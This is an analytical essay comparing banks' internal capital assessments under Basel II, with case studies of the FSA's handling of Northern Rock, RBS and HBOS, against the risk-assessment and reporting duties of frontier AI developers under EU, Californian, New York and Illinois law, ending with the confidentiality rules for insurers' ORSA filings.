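Banks' duty to assess their own capital comes from the Basel Committee's *The Second Pillar*, the part of the June 2004 Basel II framework that covers supervisory review. Under its four principles, a bank assesses how much capital it needs and plans how to meet that need. The supervisor reviews the assessment and plan, expects the bank to hold more capital than the Pillar 1 minimum, and steps in early.

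The Committee wanted supervisors to examine each bank's analysis in detail, because an error in the method or assumptions can change the result substantially. It also warned them not to end up managing the bank. Besides holding extra capital, a bank could tighten its limits, set aside more money for bad loans or improve its controls. A supervisor could also require more capital temporarily while the bank fixed the problems.

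The bank's side of this is the ICAAP. The Committee left the form to the bank, but an ICAAP usually has these parts:

- **Risk identification.** The bank lists all its material risks: borrowers who don't repay, trading losses, fraud and system failures, changes in interest rates, a shortage of cash, and harder ones to measure such as damage to its reputation.
- **Internal capital.** The bank works out how much capital those risks need. Large banks often use an economic capital model, usually covering one year at a chosen level of confidence.
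- **Stress tests.** The bank estimates its losses in a recession or a market crash.
- **A capital plan.** The bank projects its capital as it grows, pays dividends and raises money.
- **Board approval.** The board sets the bank's tolerance for risk, and someone independent reviews the process.

The Basel Committee called concentrations of risk "arguably the single most important cause of major problems in banks". A bank was supposed to use its own assessment to find out whether it had lent too much to property developers, for example, because Pillar 1 would not show this.

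### How one assumption turns a surplus into a shortfall

A hypothetical bank has £100m of capital. It estimates that in a very bad year it could lose £60m on its property loans, £50m on the mortgage securities it trades and £20m through fraud and system failures. These losses add up to £130m, but the bank doesn't expect all three in the same year, so it deducts a diversification benefit from the total.

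The size of that benefit depends on correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated losses to 1 for losses that move in lockstep. The bank treats fraud and system failures as unrelated to the rest. Its staff look at ten calm years of data and put the correlation between loan losses and securities losses at 0.2:

√(60² + 50² + 20² + 2 × 0.2 × 60 × 50) = √7,700 ≈ 88

The bank reports a surplus of £12m. But both losses depend on house prices, and in a slump they would probably happen together. At a correlation of 0.8, the same calculation gives √11,300, or about £106m, and the bank is £6m short.

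| £ million | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Property loans | 60 | 60 |
| Mortgage securities | 50 | 50 |
| Fraud and system failures | 20 | 20 |
| Diversification benefit | −42 | −24 |
| Capital needed | 88 | 106 |
| Capital held | 100 | 100 |
| Surplus | 12 | −6 |

The estimate for each risk is the same in both columns, so a director who checked all three carefully but skipped the correlation would miss the problem.

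Calm years are a poor guide to how much capital a bank needs. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA, explains that losses on concentrations of loans become correlated in a downturn in ways nobody foresaw, so past data are of little help. It adds that people naturally underestimate the risk after a long good spell.

### When the duty began

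The EU wrote Basel II into its Capital Requirements Directive, and Britain's rules reflected it from 1 January 2007. Banks could delay substantial parts until 1 January 2008, as both HBOS and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New Basel Capital Accord*, American regulators at one point planned to start with the ten largest banks in January 2008. Their final rule took effect on 1 April 2008 and let banks phase it in.

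| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | Basel II rules begin in Britain and the EU, with the option to defer |
| Early 2007 | RBS and HBOS submit their first ICAAPs |
| September 2007 | Northern Rock needs emergency lending from the Bank of England |
| January 2008 | Basel II applies in full to RBS and HBOS |
| April 2008 | The American rule takes effect |
| October 2008 | RBS and HBOS fail |

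The crisis is not evidence that ICAAPs don't work, because the banks had made most of the bad loans before they wrote one. It is also unclear whether ICAAPs would have prevented the failures if they had come five years earlier, since no comparable group of banks had been through a full cycle of assessment and review. The FSA had also told banks in May 2007 that it would not use Pillar 2 to reverse any fall in capital that resulted from Basel II, so it gave up in advance one of the main things a tough review might have achieved.

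Under the previous system, the FSA already scored each British bank's risks and set it an individual capital ratio above the minimum, but by the mid-2000s it rarely changed these ratios. It left HBOS's ratio at 9% for three years while the bank took on much more risk. In June 2006 the FSA found that HBOS didn't fully comply with an earlier set of Pillar 2 requirements, introduced in January 2005. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone told the bank about this.

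The inquiries are therefore good evidence of how banks wrote their first assessments and how a supervisor handled them, but little evidence of how a mature regime works.

### Northern Rock: a review every three years

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. That funding dried up in the summer of 2007, while the bank still had capital. The FSA's internal auditors then reviewed how the FSA had supervised the bank, and the FSA published a summary of the review in March 2008.

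The auditors found that the FSA's supervisors hadn't followed up rigorously with Northern Rock's managers on how changing markets threatened the bank's business model. The supervisory team was too small, and its line managers hadn't properly checked the quality of its work (*FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock*, 2008). The FSA also had no record of some key meetings (*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*). About eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had decided that the bank merited the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its main risk reviews from two years to three (The CFO, *Risk lessons from the FSA*).

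The FSA accepted that its supervision had not been rigorous enough to challenge Northern Rock's board on its risk management and its understanding of its business model. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The audit is evidence of how closely the FSA supervised the bank, but it doesn't test whether a good internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) would have helped.

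### RBS: a question worth £3.1bn

RBS was one of the world's largest banks when it failed, and the British government put £45.5bn into it to prevent a collapse. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) describes in unusual detail what happened to the bank's first ICAAP.

RBS had calculated how much capital it needed at a 96% confidence level, which meant the capital would run out in about one year in 25. Other British banks mostly used levels between 99.5% and 99.9%, and at 99.9% capital would run out in about one year in 1,000. The FSA had not prescribed a level, but it asked RBS to redo the calculation at 99.9%, which raised the amount RBS needed above its Pillar 1 requirement from £4bn to £7.1bn.

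The FSA found the gap but decided not to impose the higher figure. Its supervisors noted that the figure would exceed what they asked of similar banks and be far above RBS's existing requirement, and that the FSA would have to explain "why we so massively underestimated" the bank's risks before. Supervisors who have accepted low figures for years have a reason to keep accepting them, because raising them would mean explaining the earlier error.

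In September 2007 the FSA gave RBS interim guidance to hold capital of 110% of its Pillar 1 requirement plus £1.7bn for pension risk. The FSA considered this cautious enough to push RBS to improve its capital assessment, but RBS's own risk managers noted that it was at the lower end of what the market expected for British banks. The FSA meant to finish its review within six months, but gave priority to other work and never did.

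The review also looked at RBS as it stood in the summer of 2007 and left out the planned takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS completed that purchase in October, mostly with borrowed money, and its capital ratios fell.

RBS's capital planning was no better than its ICAAP. A board paper in March 2008 still forecast a capital ratio of over 11% at the end of the month. On 3 April the bank told the FSA that the figure was probably 9.01%, just below the 9.10% in the FSA's guidance. RBS had counted on the FSA approving new models that would have cut its risk-weighted assets (the risk-adjusted total to which the Pillar 1 percentage applies) by £62bn, but the approval hadn't arrived. RBS later concluded that it had never fallen below the guidance. The FSA thought it had, but never established the final figure.

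The FSA's review team thought that a tougher requirement might have made RBS raise money earlier but would not have saved it. As the regulator, the FSA had an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it, since £3.1bn is about 7% of what the government had to put in.

### HBOS: a good document and a thin review

Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS, which lent heavily to property companies. The FSA considered HBOS's first ICAAP one of the better ones and thought it covered everything the regulator expected to see. HBOS failed in the same month as RBS.

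The FSA's final guidance was that HBOS should hold £24.3bn of capital, £2bn above the Pillar 1 minimum and £4.2bn above what HBOS thought it needed. Those figures imply that HBOS put its own need about £2.2bn below the minimum, in an exercise meant to find the risks that the minimum missed. HBOS's requirement, set at 103.6% of Pillar 1 plus £1.2bn, was nevertheless lighter than RBS's. A supervisor of AI developers could make the same mistake if it graded safety assessments on how complete they looked.

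According to the FCA and PRA, the FSA was still working out how to review banks' capital assessments and had too few staff. It assessed risks one at a time and didn't consider how they might interact. Considering those interactions would have brought up the correlation in the invented bank. The FSA also relied on HBOS's managers having checked their own capital assessment (ICAAP).

Concentration was the risk most clearly underestimated. The FSA used a simple scoring tool that added capital only for HBOS's concentration in Britain. An FSA panel added some for commercial property, but none for very large loans to single borrowers. The total was £0.8bn, little changed from 2003. HBOS's largest corporate exposure was £2.3bn. If that borrower had defaulted and HBOS had recovered half the money, the loss of about £1.15bn would have exceeded the full £0.8bn.

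The stress test had a similar weakness. The FSA thought HBOS's recession scenario was too mild and added £500m, but it postponed the more important question of whether HBOS could take the steps it was relying on to protect its capital. By the time the panel met in November 2007, HBOS was already taking those steps and finding them harder than planned. The FSA must have known about the problem, because David Strachan, who by 2007 was its director responsible for supervising HBOS, had criticised insurers in 2005 for relying too much on management to get them out of trouble.

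### What the better firms did differently

The British inquiries looked only at banks that failed, but the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared firms that did well with firms that did badly. Supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States reviewed 11 of the largest banks and securities firms. Most of the losses up to the end of 2007 came from concentrated holdings of securities backed by risky American mortgages. Some firms had chosen to keep large amounts of the supposedly safest slices without understanding their risks.

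The better firms differed in how they used information:

- They looked at exposures across the whole firm, and senior managers talked to each other about them.
- They made their own judgements about what complex securities were worth, before and after the market turned.
- They used many measures of the same risk, could change the assumptions quickly and relied more on scenarios.
- They kept tighter control of the firm's overall size, cash and capital, often with the treasury and risk teams working closely together.

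Some of the weaker firms had underestimated the chance that they would have to take back investments they had moved into separate vehicles, or keep loans they had meant to sell.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged each firm's practices, which may have biased their view of firms that were merely lucky. The group also warned that its sample was small and that the turmoil wasn't over. Its report came out in March 2008, six months before the worst of the crisis, and some of the firms it rated well may have done badly later.

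### Models, boards or supervisors?

The banks' models were wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some firms coped better by using several measures and changing their assumptions. From August 2007, some of RBS's daily trading results were eight times larger than its model's estimate of a bad day, and its internal auditors later found that the historical data hadn't captured movements on that scale. HBOS's models of corporate lending significantly underestimated risk, and in August 2008 it still classed 87% of its Irish property development loans as good or better. RBS's 96% confidence level, however, was a choice rather than a modelling error, and the FSA spotted it within months.

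There is strong evidence on how boards handled risk in general, but little on how they used the ICAAP. In 2006 the FSA found that HBOS hadn't set out its appetite for risk clearly enough to judge what its stress tests meant. The HBOS inquiry concluded that the board had failed to challenge a flawed business model. It also saw no evidence that HBOS had evaluated its board in 2005, 2006 or 2007, although HBOS had said in its annual reports that it did, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2015) notes. RBS's board approved the takeover of ABN AMRO after receiving what the FSA described as two lever arch folders and a CD. The FSA concluded that RBS's failure ultimately resulted from poor decisions by its managers and board, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*. Both boards handled risk badly, but it is harder to say whether they ignored their ICAAPs, because they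 had settled their strategies before the first ICAAPs existed.

Weak supervisory challenge is the best documented of the three, mostly through regulators admitting their own faults or those of a predecessor. The FSA found the gap in RBS's assessment but left most of it unaddressed, and it did little original checking of HBOS's. It had also chosen to supervise lightly. In June 2005 its chairman, Callum McCarthy, assured Tony Blair, the prime minister, that the FSA used only a fraction of the staff that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size and importance.

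The evidence most strongly supports the third explanation of what went wrong with the self-assessments. Poor use of risk information by boards and senior managers better explains why some firms lost much more than others. Neither problem would have mattered as much if the minimum capital requirement for all banks had been adequate. By the later Basel III definition, RBS had core capital of about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. Basel III requires a bank like RBS to have at least 9.5% in normal times, and no plausible Pillar 2 add-on would have closed a gap that large.

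### The Basel Committee's changes in 2009

In its March 2008 letter, the Senior Supervisors Group promised to support changes to Basel II that would encourage more forward-looking measures of risk and deal better with securitisation and reputational risk. The Basel Committee took up much of this in 2009. In May it published principles for stress testing, under which supervisors should challenge the scope and severity of a bank's scenarios where necessary and could ask for reverse stress tests.

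In July 2009 the Committee's *Enhancements to the Basel II framework* added guidance to Pillar 2. Boards and senior managers had to oversee risk across the whole firm and look for concentrations that build up across different businesses, such as exposure to property through both loans and mortgage securities. Banks also had to count the risks in off-balance-sheet vehicles, including any they might rescue to protect their reputation. The guidance also covered valuation, liquidity and pay, and the Committee expected banks and supervisors to start applying it immediately.

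These changes matched the faults the inquiries had described, but they mostly concerned what supervisors should look for. In 2007 the FSA already knew what was wrong at RBS and had the means to ask for more capital, and new guidance can't make a supervisor willing to use them. The Basel Committee also kept the four principles, and its current text, dated December 2019, still starts with the bank's own process. The Committee made its larger change under Pillar 1, where Basel III, published in December 2010, raised the amount and quality of capital that every bank must hold, whatever its own assessment concludes.

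## What frontier AI developers already have to assess and report

Frontier AI developers face no capital requirements, and few governments have assigned a body to supervise them continuously. But the European Union and three American states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to assess certain risks using their own methods and report some information about the results. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add compulsory audits in 2028.

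### Which companies the laws cover

The three state laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500m of revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers.

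The EU's AI Act places its most demanding duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", regardless of the company's revenue. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the company can contest the presumption.

Three hypothetical developers, all of which sell their models in the EU, show how the tests work:

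| Developer | Revenue | Training operations | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | $3bn | 6 × 10²⁵, then 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Wren | $300m | 2 × 10²⁶ | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Covered |
| Osprey | $40bn | 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |

Heron crosses the American threshold only because the laws count the computing power used for reinforcement learning. Wren used almost twice as much computing power as Heron, but it only has to publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty clauses name only large frontier developers, so Wren would not face a fine under them for breaching these duties. If a company with $1bn of revenue bought control of Wren, all the duties would apply, much as a small insurer can come under the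 ORSA rules because of its group.

### The EU: a report on each model

Under the AI Act, a company that offers a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Meta announced that it wouldn't sign, but it has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

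A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks, including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, normally before the model goes on the EU market. The report has to justify the company's conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

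The AI Office can ask for documents and evaluate a model directly, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. No American state agency has comparable powers over a frontier model.

### California, New York and Illinois: a published framework

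California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't set any of the thresholds.

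New York's wording on frameworks is slightly tougher than California's, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks as identical. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which gives New York a better basis for rejecting a vague framework.

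In all three states, a large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from the model, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU's system, in which companies report directly to regulators. The contrast is fair for model reports, but California also has a confidential channel for reporting risks inside the company.

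The laws also define which catastrophes count. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Suppose a model's unsupervised thefts cost 20 companies $100m each. The total is $2bn, but if each theft is a separate incident, none reaches the threshold. An insurer, by contrast, must work out for itself what its material risks are and cover all of them in its self-assessment.

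Under the state laws, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty, whereas the American ORSA Model Act penalises only a late report. The risk of a penalty gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. A developer that has promised too much can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

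### Summaries of risk inside the company

Developers use their own models to write code and do research, sometimes long before anyone outside can use them. A report due only at release would not cover this period. All three state laws therefore require a large developer to send an agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The agencies keep the summaries confidential.

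The phrase "any assessment" is weak because the clause requires the company to summarise its assessments but does not directly require it to carry any out. The duty to assess comes indirectly from the framework, which must explain how the company assesses internal risks and which the company must follow. If Heron's framework provided for one assessment a year, Heron might have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters.

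A developer in California can choose an alternative schedule but must tell the Office of Emergency Services, while one in New York can only request an alternative, and the oversight office has to agree. In Illinois, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

New York's choice of agency is the most interesting for a comparison with insurance, because its oversight office is inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The office reports to the department's superintendent. The department's staff already have experience of confidential self-assessments, but they will still need people who understand frontier models. The law lets the department charge large developers for the cost of running the regime, which should make it easier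 to hire those people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's office can also make rules, including ones that require additional reporting. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such general power. Both laws require the agency to review reports of critical safety incidents, but neither requires it to review the summaries.

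### Illinois: an independent audit

Illinois, which enacted its law in July 2026, is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature left the audits out of the final law.

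The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the audit's terms. The details here are from the version the Senate passed, and the enacted Public Act governs wherever the two differ. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The auditor's report assesses the developer's internal controls and explains any material deviations from the law, and the lead auditor signs it.

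The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. If Heron's framework set a very high threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and Heron applied it faithfully, the auditor could issue a clean report. The ORSA attestation has the same limit, but the audit improves on it because an outsider does the checking and looks at the company's controls.

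In the Senate's version, the developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days. The agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, so the state may see less than the auditor.

### Penalties and powers compared

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois (Senate's version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular duty | Report on each model, with updates | Report at each release; internal-use summary every three months or on the developer's schedule | The same, but the office must agree to another schedule | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit |
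| Recipient | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general for some reports |
| Who can challenge it | AI Office and Commission | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court; the office through its rules | Auditor; attorney general, in court |
| Largest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |

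The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A large developer that skipped four quarterly summaries could owe up to $4m in California and up to $10m in New York, if a court counted each one as a separate violation. With $20bn of revenue, the same developer could be fined up to $600m under the EU rules. The state penalties would not change the economics of a product launch, though they could matter to a company worried about its reputation.

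### Auditors in California and promises in Washington

California's governor signed two more laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to take steps, by 1 January 2028, towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have helped developers in court by presuming that a company with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final summary includes no such incentive and no duty on developers.

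California's AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. A version from March 2026, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, banned conflicts of interest and required the state to accept reports of misconduct.

California is therefore setting standards for auditors, although no Californian law requires frontier developers to hire one. Illinois requires an audit, but its law does not create a registry of auditors. Because the Illinois auditor must have demonstrated competence, an Illinois developer might reasonably choose one with Californian credentials.

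At the federal level, frontier AI developers have only made a pledge. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (October 2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

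The accord may have some indirect legal effect. All three states bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely told the public it had an external auditor for this purpose might break those laws, even though it was free not to appoint one.

An article in Lawfare proposes a binding version, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. This company-level regime would have a real supervisor, though the industry would have a large part in writing the rules.

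### What companies assess by their own policy

The leading developers were assessing their models before any of these laws existed. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, around safety roadmaps and Risk Reports, in which the company gives its own account of the risks its models pose (Anthropic, April 2026, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*).

The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the change breaks the link between the assessment and what the company does next. An insurer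 that finds it is short of capital has to respond, and its competitors face the same rule. Anthropic's commitment was always going to be hard to keep because no supervisor held its competitors to it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, into levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The assessment led to a restriction, but OpenAI wrote the levels, decided which one Astra had reached and judged what response was sufficient.

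Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic's pause commitment is a clear example of a retreat. The group wants a federal law, so it has an interest in making voluntary policies look weak, but it is right that a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it finds the policy inconvenient. The policy gains some legal weight only if the company publishes it as its framework under a state law.

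### Should the duty follow the model or the company?

Some of these duties apply to a model, including the EU's evaluations and reports and the reports that the states require at each release. Others apply to the company, including the published framework, the summaries of internal risk and the Illinois audit. The company-level duties in the state laws still depend on a model, because a company is covered only if it has trained one with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state laws therefore don't cover Osprey, despite its $40bn of revenue.

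Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. They favour triggers based on the company itself, such as its spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from things a company does across all its models, like how it secures them against theft or lets them do research internally, and a regime built around product releases handles those badly.

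Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), for a period, capabilities grew mainly with the scale of initial training, so regulators could track which companies were buying scarce chips and energy and roughly predict what the next model could do. If progress comes from other methods, a company could build a dangerous model without crossing the compute threshold.

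Banking offers another reason to assess the whole company. An AI developer that assessed its models one at a time would repeat the FSA's mistake with HBOS. One model might be good at finding weaknesses in software and another at operating for days without supervision. Each might pass its own assessment, but an internal system that combined them could be more dangerous than either.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues for compute thresholds because compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, regulators can define and verify it fairly easily, and the cost of large training runs automatically exempts small developers. A company's research spending is harder to verify, because the company decides what to call research.

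Size thresholds can also exclude developers of dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell would already fall below the $500m revenue threshold. Spending would be a better measure than revenue for such a laboratory, but a spending threshold wouldn't cover a small company that cheaply adapted another developer's model.

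The hardest objection concerns models that leave the company. An insurer's risks stay on its books, but if Heron publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy and modify the model, and improving Heron's controls won't make those copies safer. Assessing that model before release is therefore more useful than reviewing the company every year.

A sensible law therefore needs a company-level duty that covers security, internal use and the combined effect of all the company's models, plus a separate assessment of each model that could cause severe harm. The state laws already have roughly this structure, and their main fault is how they decide which companies to cover. They could cover any company that meets either a compute test or a spending test, which would add Osprey and still include Heron.

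The trigger is easier to update in the EU than in California. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, notes that the Commission can change the EU's thresholds through a delegated act, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can check. Those criteria will tend to favour simple measures like compute, even if such measures become less accurate.

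### The nearest thing to an ORSA

The summaries of internal risk come closest to the ORSA Summary Reports that insurance commissioners receive. Both are confidential and recurring, and both cover a company's own operations using the company's own methods.

The state AI laws don't require a signature or board involvement for summaries of risk assessments, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to see the underlying assessments. Developers also don't have to state in a summary whether their safeguards are adequate, or what they will do if they aren't.

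Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That is right about the state laws, but too sweeping if it includes the EU, where companies must by law assess and mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can act if they don't. This enforcement power makes the EU's model report the stronger document, although it covers only one model at a time.

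New York has the best chance of combining the two. Its office could use its rulemaking power to ask for the full assessment, a senior executive's signature and a record of what the board decided, without a new law. A developer might argue in court that some of this goes beyond "reporting". Only the legislature could give the office the power to order a company to strengthen its safeguards or keep a model off its internal systems.

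## Confidentiality and legal privilege

The AI laws keep summaries confidential, following a practice common to every insurance and banking regime in the earlier sections. But "confidential" can mean several things in law. For example, a journalist may be unable to get a report from the supervisor, while someone suing the firm may be able to get it from the firm.

### What section 8 protects

Section 8 of the NAIC's Model Act gives ORSA filings six protections:

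- Anyone can ask a state agency for its documents under an open-records law, but the agency can't release ORSA filings this way.
- Nobody can use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, to get the filings from the insurance department.
- Private litigants can't obtain the filings in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents, or use them as evidence.
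- Officials can't testify about the filings in a private lawsuit. The section says they are neither "permitted or required" to, so an examiner who wanted to help the policyholders couldn't.
- Giving a document to the commissioner doesn't waive any existing privilege, meaning a legal rule that keeps a document or testimony out of court. If an insurer includes its lawyer's advice in the supporting papers, the advice stays privileged.
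- The commissioner can share the filings only with other financial regulators, the NAIC and consultants, who must agree in writing to keep them secret and show that they have the legal authority to do so.

These rules let the insurer's own supervisor, the commissioner, use the filings in enforcement, but the commissioner must not "otherwise" make them public without the insurer's written consent. The word "otherwise" implies that a report could become public during an enforcement case.

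The sharing rules are strict in practice too. The NAIC's *ORSA Information Sharing Best Practices* encourages the lead state to share its own analysis instead of the report. If the receiving state's secrecy law looks weak, the sender can provide a read-only copy, let officials view the report on site or refuse to share it. The insurer must consent in writing before a consultant sees its report. The NAIC is unsure whether that rule covers an examiner's notes that are merely copied and pasted from the report.

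The NAIC and consultants must not keep filings in a permanent database after they finish their analysis. The Model Act sets no deadline for removing the filings, but the Wisconsin Legislature's *2013 Wisconsin Act 279* (2014) gives them two years to destroy or return them. The ban prevents a single leak from exposing the whole industry's weaknesses. It also prevents the NAIC from building a national record that could show whether failed insurers had identified the risk that caused their failure. State departments can keep their own copies, but each would hold only part of that record.

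### How American banking secrecy differs

Bank supervisors' secrecy mainly protects what the supervisor writes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treats its examination reports and letters as its own property. A bank generally needs the agency's approval to show them to outsiders, though the agency has proposed loosening this rule (OCC 2026). An insurer, by contrast, is free under section 8 to publish its own ORSA.

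Congress exempted bank examination records from the federal public-records law but never passed a statute to keep them out of private lawsuits, so judges developed the bank examination privilege. In a leading D.C. Circuit case, *In re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, claimed that its officers had misled them about bad loans. They asked the OCC and the Federal Reserve for their examination reports and for examiners' notes of interviews with bank staff.

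The trial judge ordered the agencies to hand over the reports, essentially because the bank already had copies. The appeal court rejected that reasoning, because supervisors have to show a bank their findings if they want it to respond. But it upheld the order to hand over the factual parts of the interview notes, since the privilege protects only examiners' opinions and recommendations.

A court can override even that protection for good cause. The judge has to consider at least five factors: how relevant the evidence is, whether other evidence is available, how serious the case is, what part the government plays in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. In a 1993 case the D.C. Circuit added that judges can't rely solely on an agency's own secrecy regulations.

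The bank examination privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't defend it alone. It is also unpredictable, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*, because federal courts use it in cases under federal law but apply state privilege rules in cases under state law. In a Kentucky lawsuit, a federal judge ruled that records of two federal regulators weren't protected, because Kentucky didn't recognise the privilege. The judge vacated the decision after the parties settled. In a Texas case under the federal False Claims Act, the judge set aside West Virginia's strict secrecy law and allowed discovery of that state's examination records.

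The Texas case is a warning for insurers because section 8 is also state law. A federal court would normally follow the state's privilege rules if policyholders sued under state law. But if shareholders sued under federal securities law, section 8 wouldn't bind the court, and even the department's copy could be at risk of disclosure.

### Britain's criminal penalty

In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars the PRA, and anyone who gets confidential information from it, from disclosing that information without the consent of both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns. A breach is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. There are exceptions, including for sharing with other regulators, and the section doesn't cover summaries that conceal the firm's identity.

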